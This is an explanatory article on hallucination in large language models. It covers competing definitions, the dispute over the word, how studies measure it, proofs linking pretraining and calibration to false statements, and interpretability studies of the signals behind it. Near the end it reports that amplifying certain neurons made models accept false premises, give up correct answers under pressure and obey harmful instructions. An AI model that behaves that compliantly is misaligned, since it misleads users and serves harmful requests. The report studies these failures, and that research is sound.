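# Hallucination in Large Language Models and Fast-Changing Misinformation

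## How a language model answers, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Their answers are often right, but they sometimes make false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones, a failure researchers call hallucination.

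Even a simple question can lead a chatbot to hallucinate. On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT, running GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which it said trades on the New York Stock Exchange, though the fund's initials do not spell PGGB. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were made up. PGGB does stand for a real organisation, the Production Guild of Great Britain. A chatbot with no record of it could have replied "I don't know" or asked where the user had come across the letters, but none of the three did.

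One question can't show how often this happens, and newer models have since replaced those three. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination rates have fallen considerably since the early models. But *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test) that covers a dozen models, including some of the strongest of their time, still describes hallucination as unresolved.

### Next words, training and search

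To write a reply, the program takes the text so far and computes a probability for every word that could follow. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Developers can set the program to take the likeliest word every time or to draw at random in line with the probabilities. Random draws are one reason why the same question can get different answers on two tries.

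The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the program over a large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the text people wrote gets as high a probability as possible. This rewards resemblance to real text, whether or not the result is true. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". The natural continuation is a date, and the program may well supply one even if that birthday appears nowhere in the training text. They also prove that some pressure to produce errors remains even when the training text contains none.

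Later training turns the autocomplete system into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good replies, have people or other programs score its replies, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. This removes many false statements, but not all.

A model's training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and without outside sources the model has no information about anything later. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, mostly by web search, and gives them to the model before it answers. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) say in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that retrieval substantially reduces hallucination when the answer is a single fact in some document. The model can still misread the document or fail to resolve a conflict between two documents, and a page on the right topic may not contain the fact.

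Retrieval also exposes a model to misinformation and disinformation on the web. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. If someone plants a false story to deceive people, a neighbour who later shares the same text in good faith is spreading misinformation but not disinformation. A chatbot can add to misinformation by repeating the planted story or by inventing a false one.

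### A definition with two parts

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is either false but plausible and confidently stated, or unsupported by the source it is attributed to. "Plausible" excludes gibberish, which misleads nobody, and "confidently stated" excludes abstentions (replies that decline to answer) and openly hedged guesses. The definition includes unsupported statements because many chatbot answers now come with a document attached, and a reader who trusts the document will trust whatever the answer attributes to it.

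Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination", in this line of research, to work on machine translation around 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. The term widened to include false statements about the world only as models began to answer questions without a source document.

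Surveys divide hallucinations in two main ways, and Alansari and Luqman (2025) describe both in *Large Language Models Hallucination*. One way separates statements that are false about the world from statements that are not supported by a source the model was given. "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah" is an example of the first kind. For an example of the second, suppose a model reads a passage on how plastic harms marine life and, when a user asks about the harms of plastic pollution, replies that it disrupts recycling in cities. That may be true, but the passage does not support it. The literature calls this second kind "faithfulness hallucination". The name is awkward because, as Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *REFLEX*, "faithfulness" also means the match between a model's prediction and the reasoning behind it.

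The other division is based on how the text departs from its source. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic hallucinations add something the source neither confirms nor rules out. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik, 2024) illustrates this with a Spanish sentence about a boy who jumped over a creek. A translation that has a girl jumping over a river contradicts the original, and one that has the boy jumping over a large creek adds to it.

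Researchers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations differently. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measure extrinsic hallucinations against the model's training data and count unsupported additions to a document as intrinsic. In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) measures extrinsic hallucinations against training data or reality. Readers therefore need to know which definition a paper uses to interpret its "extrinsic hallucination rate".

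Liu and colleagues try to bring the whole collection under one scheme. In their opening example a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", receives the question where Holmes lives, and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summaries might call this a hallucination, since the reply contradicts the text. A researcher on general question answering might not, since the reply is true. The scheme treats their disagreement as a difference in settings that the designer of a test ought to state in advance. A reference world W fixes what is true, and may be a document, a database or the real world. A view function V fixes how much of W the model can see, and a conflict policy P fixes which source wins when two disagree. With these in place, a truth function marks every atomic claim in the output (the smallest part that can be true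 or false by itself) as true, false or unknown. For an input x and an output y with the set of claims C(y):

y hallucinates if and only if some claim c in C(y) has T(x, c) = false, given W and P.

*HalluWorld* applies the scheme to small artificial worlds, such as grids and chess positions, in which every fact is recorded. The strongest models made almost no errors about what they had directly observed, but they still made errors about what they had to remember and what would happen next.

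The scheme is good at exposing unstated choices, but it has a weakness as a definition. Liu and colleagues want "hallucination" to mean a wrong internal picture of the world, and to exclude cases in which a model registers its own uncertainty but training has pushed it to sound sure. The formula cannot make that distinction because it uses only the output. "Perfect Guard Group Buy" is false, so the formula counts it as a hallucination. Whether it also fits their intended meaning depends on what happened inside DeepSeek's model, which readers cannot see from the answer.

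Some disagreements that seem factual also come from different definitions of hallucination. Cossio presents a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof assigns each input exactly one correct output and shows that, for any such model, there is some possible set of correct outputs that the model fails to match. It counts every mismatch as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when the correct output is something else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. These claims are compatible because they use different definitions of hallucination.

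### The dispute over the word

Many people dislike the term "hallucination". In medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and Berberette and colleagues object that a language model does not perceive at all. People have proposed several other terms.

Calling the PGGB answers lies would imply that the three systems took them to be false and meant to deceive, but nothing in the answers suggests that any of the systems had the right name available and withheld it. "Lie" does fit the effect on the reader, who comes away with a false belief from a source that sounded certain. It might even fit the case mentioned above, of a model that registers doubt and has learned to hide it.

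The words "mistake" and "error" assume nothing about a model's mind, and Kalai and colleagues use "errors" in their proofs to avoid problems of definition. But both words also cover failures that are not hallucinations. Liu and colleagues describe a program that must pay on a web page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If it reports that it will click the "Submit" button, it is hallucinating, because that button does not exist. A program that registered both buttons correctly but pressed "Cancel" would have made a planning mistake without hallucinating. A wrong guess that opens with "I'm not sure, but" is also a mistake, though the reader has fair warning.

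"Confabulation" also comes from medicine, where it means producing false memories with no intention to deceive. Berberette and colleagues think it is a more accurate term for that reason. But they define it as output generated "with the intention of accurately fulfilling the user's prompt", which attributes an intention to the model, although they insist in the same paper that models have no awareness. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) object in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that the clinical word refers to filling a gap where a memory is missing or out of reach, and that a model has no such gap if it gets a question wrong in one wording and right in another. They keep "confabulation" for errors that persist in every rewording.

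Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that "bullshit" is the right name for the output of these programs. They take the term from Harry Frankfurt, whose definition appears in a Language Log post also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*. On Frankfurt's account, a liar misrepresents the facts, or what he takes them to be, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may say nothing false. Hicks and colleagues argue that the term fits because the programs cannot care about truth and their makers designed them to produce text that looks like a sincere assertion. They add that the choice of term matters in practice because metaphors shape what policymakers and the public expect of a technology.

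*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents and that a program is not one. This objection has some force, because Frankfurt's bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about what he is doing, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater still say in their *Correction* (2024) that they are not confident chatbots have any intentions. Their case must therefore rest on indifference to truth alone. Routledge makes a more practical objection in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, which is that people need memorable concepts for specific kinds of bad output, and a blanket moral judgement doesn't provide them. I think this objection settles the matter for anyone who wants to count failures.

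If indifference to truth makes a statement bullshit, then a language model's correct answers are bullshit too, and we can't use the word to distinguish a wrong answer like "Perfect Guard Group Buy" from the correct one, the Production Guild of Great Britain.

The term "hallucination" remains in use mostly out of habit. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40 per cent of researchers preferred "fabrication", but Liu and colleagues are probably right that nobody can now replace the older term.

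### Five hard cases

Definitions that agree about PGGB come apart on less tidy answers. The last column applies the two-part definition given above.

| Case | Any factual error | Confident error | No support in the source | Mismatch with training data or input (Bang and colleagues) | Two-part definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess that is true | No | No | No source to check | Yes, if the training data lack it | No |
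| Fact that was true last month | Yes | Yes | No source to check | No | Yes |
| Accurate summary of a false article | Only if stated as fact | Only if stated as fact | No | No | Only if stated as fact |
| True detail missing from the source | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer that accepts a false premise | Yes | Yes | Not if the question is the source | Yes, if the training data lack support for it | Yes |

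Suppose a model with no trace of PGGB in its training text had guessed "Production Guild of Great Britain". Most definitions would not count this as a hallucination because it is true, but Bang and colleagues' criterion would, at least on a natural reading. They classify a chatbot's description of "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, as a hallucination because the training data contain no such shop, and the same reasoning would apply to a correct guess with no basis in the training data. This view has some merit because the guess was no better founded than the three wrong ones. But outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, whereas anyone can look up the guild, and a model that guesses will in any case give wrong answers over many questions.

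Stale facts matter most for news. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model with a September 2023 cutoff that is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held. It answers Tokyo, but the right answer is Paris. They don't count this as a hallucination, since the answer agrees with everything the model learned. They make this distinction because a model can avoid inventing facts by abstaining, while fixing outdated knowledge requires new information. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, list missing information after the cutoff among the causes of confabulation. For Liu and colleagues, it depends on whether the reference world is today's world or a snapshot from an earlier date. If a person asks what is true now and the model presents last month's answer as current, the two-part definition counts that confident falsehood as a hallucination.

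An accurate summary of a false article is not a hallucination under any source-based definition, because the article supports it. Whether the summary is false depends on whether it attributes the claim to the article. If an article wrongly reports that a minister has resigned, "The article reports that the minister has resigned" is true, but "The minister has resigned" is false. A model that leaves out the attribution asserts someone else's misinformation as its own claim. A true answer can also be a hallucination. Bang and colleagues give a model a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and ask where, according to the document, the games took place. The answer "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the games were in Paris.

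Definitions of hallucination differ most clearly on true statements that are missing from the source text. In Alansari and Luqman's example, an answer about *Pride and Prejudice* names the right author and adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797", a detail absent from the reference text. This addition is a hallucination under the older, source-based definition, but not under one that counts only factual errors. About three quarters of the papers in Kim and colleagues' audit, described below, use a definition of the second kind.

 

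Liu and colleagues' scheme classes the added detail as false, and therefore as a hallucination, if the designer treats the source as complete. Otherwise the detail is unknown, and an unknown claim is not a hallucination. The scheme is meant to absorb the older definition, but it does so only when the designer treats the source as complete.

A false premise is a false assumption in the question. In Liu and colleagues' example, a user places a country called Freedonia on the coast north of New York and asks for its capital. The retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. The capital and its location are false, while the population is unknown. If the user's question were treated as the source, an answer that accepted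 its premise would be faithful to the source, so the conflict policy has to put the document first. Short answers are harder to judge. People who hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" tend to reply "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The word "two" is not false by itself, so it is an error only if the judge counts the premise it implicitly accepts.

### What studies of hallucination have measured

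Kim and colleagues took all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by how they defined the term. Forty per cent defined it as any factually incorrect output, however hedged, 35 per cent as a confident or plausible error, 21 per cent as output unfaithful to a given document, and 4 per cent as output that contradicts itself. Two papers can therefore both report a fall in hallucination while measuring different things. Liu and colleagues note that a model may become more faithful to documents while becoming less factually accurate.

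The audit's percentages are approximate. Its four categories have no place for a mismatch with training data, and it puts *HalluLens* under "any factual error", the definition that Bang and colleagues wrote to oppose. One paper does not change the broad picture of a divided field, though. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper. Twenty-three thought researchers should keep hallucination apart from uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows *HalluLens* in separating hallucination from factuality, and pairs three of its tasks with a benchmark that checks answers against retrieved documents.

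To show that the mixture matters, Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models answered factual questions without any documents. For each question that a model got wrong, the researchers tried rewordings, different instructions and different settings for picking words. If any variant produced the right answer, they labelled the error a "semantic illusion", a term taken from research on the Moses question. If no variant did, but the model expressed doubt at least once, they labelled the error "expressed uncertainty" and did not count it as hallucination. They classed the remaining errors as confabulations.

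The labels help predict whether a correction method will work. The seven methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30 per cent of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only about 4 per cent of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting around 20 per cent. A single "hallucination rate" would have hidden this difference. However, one answer that is correct by chance among the variants is enough to turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, so the labels don't cleanly separate missing knowledge from badly used knowledge.

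Kim and colleagues' other main finding, that hallucination detection tools mostly measure admitted doubt, is less secure. The seven methods gave their highest average hallucination score, 0.61, to the "expressed uncertainty" group, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. But a question enters that group if the model hedges under any one variant. The tools scored only the answer to the original wording, which may have been wrong and entirely confident, and a high score would then have been correct. When the researchers added an instruction that invited "I don't know", the group grew from 2 to 32 per cent of the wrongly answered questions, although the original questions stayed the same.

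## Why training produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues gave the main mathematical explanation of hallucination, a proof that pretraining leaves some pressure to err even when the training text contains no errors. It appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. In outline, a program that writes text can also be used to judge text. Some judgements are impossible to get right, and a program that gets them wrong while closely matching its training text must also write falsehoods.

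### Judging a text and writing one

The training text can be treated as a finite sample from an endless source of true text. Kalai and colleagues define a task called "Is-It-Valid", which is to separate true statements from false ones in a long list. Half the statements come from that source, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can attempt this task because it gives every text a probability, and a text counts as valid if its probability is above a chosen cut-off.

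Theorem 1 ties the model's mistakes at sorting to the mistakes in its writing:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible errors, so |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each. "I don't know" belongs to V.
- err is the probability that a text from the model belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the share of the list that the model sorts wrongly when the cut-off is 1/|E|.
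- δ is the calibration error. Some share of the model's own output lies above the cut-off, and so does some share of the source. δ is the gap between those two shares.

The proof considers the two kinds of sorting error in turn, one of which is accepting a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the list, because the false half is spread evenly over E. If the model accepts a falsehood, it writes it with probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice the falsehood's share of the list. Accepted falsehoods therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

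The other kind of error is rejecting a true text. Suppose the rejected true texts make up a share m of the source. They are m/2 of the list, and doubling gives m. By the definition of δ, the model must write texts from below the cut-off with a probability of at least m − δ. True texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least m − δ − |V|/|E|, is the probability of writing a falsehood. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

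The bound can be very tight. Suppose the source always gives a certain person's birthday correctly, but the sample that the model learned from never mentions it. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and a model with no information about the birthday gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. Half the list is true, so err_iiv is one half. The model gives no reply a probability above the cut-off, so δ is zero. Two replies are valid, the right date and "I don't know", so the theorem puts the error rate at no less than 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7 per cent.

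### Why pretraining keeps the calibration error small

The theorem allows for a model that never errs, because its lower bound on the error rate disappears when δ is large enough. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would be one example. In the birthday example, all of its output would lie above the cut-off and none of the source would, so δ would be 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore need to explain why pretraining leads away from such models.

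In the usual sense, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration as measured by δ is a much weaker condition, because δ compares only two totals at a single cut-off. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities could estimate δ from samples of training texts and of the model's outputs.

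Pretraining minimises a loss L, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x from the source, where p̂(x) is the model's probability for x. Now multiply every probability above the cut-off by a number s, and rescale so that the total is still 1. At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the loss is

dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A)

Here A is the set of texts above the cut-off, p̂(A) is the share of the model's output that falls in A, and p(A) is the share of the source that does. The size of this slope equals δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to imitate the rescaling, which is a mild assumption for a large network.

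According to OpenAI's preprint, the pressure to err comes from fitting the distribution of the training text, whether or not a model writes one word at a time. A popular explanation holds that models hallucinate because they begin sentences they cannot finish truthfully, such as "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". The preprint's counterargument is that any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a series of next-word predictions, and that people also produce one word at a time.

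### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 yields a number only if we know how well a model can sort. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown how to quantify the errors for one kind of fact. Its example is the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. If the training text does not contain this fact, a model cannot infer from the rest of the text whether the claim is true. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which follow from a rule.

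Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the "missing mass", the probability that the next example from a source will be something new. Here it is used to estimate how often a model will need an arbitrary fact that its training text lacks. The estimate is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that occur exactly once in N draws from the source, divided by N. If a fact comes up with probability q in each draw, the chance that it is absent from all N draws and appears in the next one is q(1 − q)ᴺ. The same fact adds q(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹ to the expected singleton rate, which is nearly the same number when q is small. Summing over all facts shows that the singleton rate is a good estimate of the missing mass.

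The remaining step concerns questions that the training text never answered. Since the right answer has left no trace there, we may as well imagine picking it at random after training is over. Whichever answers the model accepts or rejects, it will then sort no better than a coin toss on average. So err_iiv is at least about half the missing mass, and Theorem 1 doubles it. With the corrections included, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

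err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the number of wrong answers to the question that has fewest. The first correction is the |V|/|E| of Theorem 1, with two valid replies to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The next one allows for luck in the sampling.

Take birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates, 100 million training examples and δ = 0. The floor is

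0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln 100,000,000)/10,000 ≈ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

so at least 18 per cent of the model's replies will be false dates. The size of the sample matters a good deal. With one million examples the floor drops to about 8 per cent, and with ten thousand it disappears. The theorem also has an upper half, which describes a calibrated model that memorises every date it has seen and, for the rest, either abstains as often as the source does or picks a date at random. In our example its error rate is at most about 20.1 per cent, so no proof could push the floor much higher.

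Both versions of the paper simplify the result to say that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect errors on at least 20 per cent of them. This is a little loose, because the singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. Suppose the training text mentions 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's ten times each. A fifth of the birthdays are singletons, but there are 820 examples, so the singleton rate is only 20/820, or 2.4 per cent. The error rate likewise gives more weight to questions that come up often.

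Country capitals are at the other extreme. Nearly all of them appear many times in any large collection of text, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the formula sets no floor on the error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong. They are much more likely to get an ordinary person's birthday wrong, because it may appear in one obituary and nowhere else. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

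More training text may not reduce the share of items that appear exactly once, known as singletons. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections this share stays constant however large the collection grows, and that developers deliberately delete duplicates. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and errors directly. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before, on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons went from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

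The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is smaller than it would be for a calibrated model, where the floor at the top end would be close to 100 per cent. Miao and Kearns found that calibration worsened as singletons became more common, which would account for the gap. They treat the bound as a guide to which quantities matter, because the exact coefficients varied between kinds of model.

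### Patterns that a model fails to learn

Language models sometimes fail at questions that anyone could work out. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, giving answers as high as 7. These models receive text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. A shortage of examples cannot explain the errors, because the rule for counting letters is the same for every word. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D.

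Kalai and colleagues treat this as a second cause of error, a poor model of a learnable pattern. Let opt(G) be the lowest sorting error that a given type of model could reach with the best possible parameters and cut-off. Since no model of that type can sort better, Theorem 1 still holds with opt(G) in place of err_iiv. If each question has exactly one right answer among C options, and abstaining is not one of them, a neater bound holds with no calibration term:

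err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

One example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both sentences end in the same two words, so the model must treat them alike. Its opt(G) is one half and C is 2, so it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

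Invented references are harder to explain. A published paper usually appears on its author's web page, in a CV and in several indexes, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala therefore concluded that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false references. Yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. When OpenAI asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model is the cause here too, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. That is plausible, but they do not calculate opt(G) for any modern network, and without that figure their explanation cannot be used to predict how many invented references to expect.

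### How realistic are the premises?

The proofs assume that the training text contains no errors, which is untrue of the web. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model that makes errors after training on error-free text will do worse after training on text with errors. This is reasonable, but false training text also changes which errors to expect. The singleton bound covers rare facts, but a popular falsehood appears many times, and a model that fits its training text well will reproduce it as readily as the name of a capital. OpenAI calls this "garbage in, garbage out" and offers no theorem for it. Later training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

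Another assumption is that each fact can be stated in only one way. Real facts can be worded in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to make errors more frequent. It also complicates calibration. A trigram model can be perfectly calibrated about the next word and still produce mostly gibberish, which is why Kalai and Vempala defined calibration over facts. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested whether real models are calibrated in a similar sense, grouping answers by meaning in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the pretrained models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated, and the small ones did about as well as the large ones. When they reasoned first, they became underconfident. These tests measured confidence in short answers, so they support a small δ only indirectly.

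The singleton bound further assumes that each right answer is a random pick from equally likely options. This is nearly true of birthdays, but a person's name or profession offers clues to their employer or home town, and a model that uses those clues will have an error rate below the bound. The theory also assumes that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where this assumption fails. That is surely right for someone researching obscure relatives, but a user who asks mostly about famous people should see fewer errors.

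Later training worsens calibration. OpenAI reprints a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but clearly less so after reinforcement learning (training that rewards high-scoring replies). According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), this kind of training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy. The chat format is part of the cause, because models show more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the same answer comes from the user.

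A large δ removes the lower bound on the error rate, but the model can still make errors. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with simple right-or-wrong rewards both worsens calibration and increases hallucination. Moving probability away from a guess helps if it goes to "I don't know", but not if it goes to another guess.

Miao and Kearns tried shifting probability towards facts the model had already learned. They trained T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies and repeated 5 per cent of the examples ten times in the last third of training. This worsened calibration, as they intended, and reduced the share of false statements by roughly 40 per cent, with little change in accuracy. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition instead increased hallucination, while early repetition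 reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent.

Finally, many chatbots can search the web. If a search returns the missing birthday, the singleton rate of the training text no longer matters for that question. Kalai and Vempala note that even a database made only from the training text could help, because it would store rare facts more reliably than the network does. OpenAI still warns against treating search as a cure. It does nothing for letter counting, and when it finds no clear answer, a model that has learned to guess will go on guessing. (The next section explains how scoring rewards this.)

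### Must a finished chatbot hallucinate?

Kalai and Vempala say that their result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", despite the title. OpenAI gives a simple counterexample: a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, will never hallucinate. A model that only recites its training examples also makes no errors if the examples contain none. Both programs are consistent with Theorem 1 because neither matches the source.

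The theorem proves that where the facts are unlearnable, a model can fit its source closely or avoid errors, but not both. Pretraining optimises for a close fit, and developers can aim to avoid errors afterwards. Kalai and colleagues conclude that well-aligned models "should be poorly calibrated", by which they mean having a large δ. A chatbot that says "I don't know" far more often than people do in its training text has a large δ. It can still be well calibrated in the usual sense, so that it is right nine times out of ten when it claims to be 90 per cent sure.

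Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Within Kalai and Vempala's framework, they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that never innovates cannot hallucinate, because the framework assumes that everything in the training data is true. They also prove that more training data cannot by itself eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates. Kalai and Vempala's bound ruled out that possibility only under an extra assumption.

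A chatbot must write new sentences to be of much use, but the theorem does not show that it must hallucinate. The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is fair for what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly write a sum that nobody has written before. The theorem therefore covers only new claims about arbitrary facts, which a chatbot can decline to make.

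A chatbot that abstained on every rare fact would also withhold the ones it could have got right. OpenAI cites other theoretical work in which any model that goes beyond its training data either produces some invalid text or fails to produce the full range of valid text. Developers decide how far to trade one failure for the other, and the mathematics does not require them to choose hallucination.

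### Signals inside the network

Theorem 1 treats a model as a table of probabilities, so it cannot explain how a network comes to answer one question and decline another. In a March 2025 report in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread series, researchers traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked with features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that they could match to a recognisable idea. For a given prompt, they mapped which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced the next word.

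One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known sportsman. When the researchers had the model just continue the text, as a freshly pretrained model would, it wrote "Pickleball". When it answered as an assistant, it apologised and said it had no definite record of him. The map showed a group of "can't answer" features behind the apology. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user switch these on, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Anthropic called it counter-intuitive that Claude declines by default.

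For Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball" because his name activated features for known people and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. To check this reading, the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed them in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

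The mechanism suggests how a hallucination can occur. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without this intervention.

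If this is right, the switch responds to the name, whereas the singleton bound depends on how often the particular fact appears in training. The riskiest question would then be an obscure one about a famous person. Invented references would also have a more specific cause than a "poor model", although one paper title is weak evidence for that.

The researchers acknowledge that much remains unexplained. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, although their account suggests that it might. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, which suggests that the map contains only part of the mechanism. All of these findings come from a handful of prompts to one model.

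In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions and measured how much each neuron (one of the network's small computing units) contributed while the model was producing the answer itself. They then fitted a classifier that could use only a few neurons. It selected between 1 and 35 in every 100,000 and identified hallucinated answers to trivia questions with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

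The selected neurons also did well on questions about things that do not exist, such as an imaginary medicine, with 96 per cent accuracy in Gemma 3 27B. Gao and colleagues say that the selected neurons beat random neurons in every model and setting, but their own results for Llama 3.1 8B show 43 per cent accuracy on these questions, compared with 51 per cent for random neurons.

When the team amplified the neurons, the models generally became more compliant: they more often accepted false premises, followed misleading documents, gave up correct answers under pressure and obeyed harmful instructions, though the increase was not steady across levels of amplification. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to go along with the user. They also report that the same neurons predict hallucinations in the pretrained models, before any later training. This agrees with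 the view that hallucination begins in pretraining, but the study does not test the singleton bound, because it did not vary how often facts appeared in the training data.

A re-test weakens the case for special hallucination neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models, using only questions that a model got right in all ten attempts or wrong in all ten. Detection worked again, to varying degrees. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Gemma 3 4B scored 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions that people had typed into a search engine.

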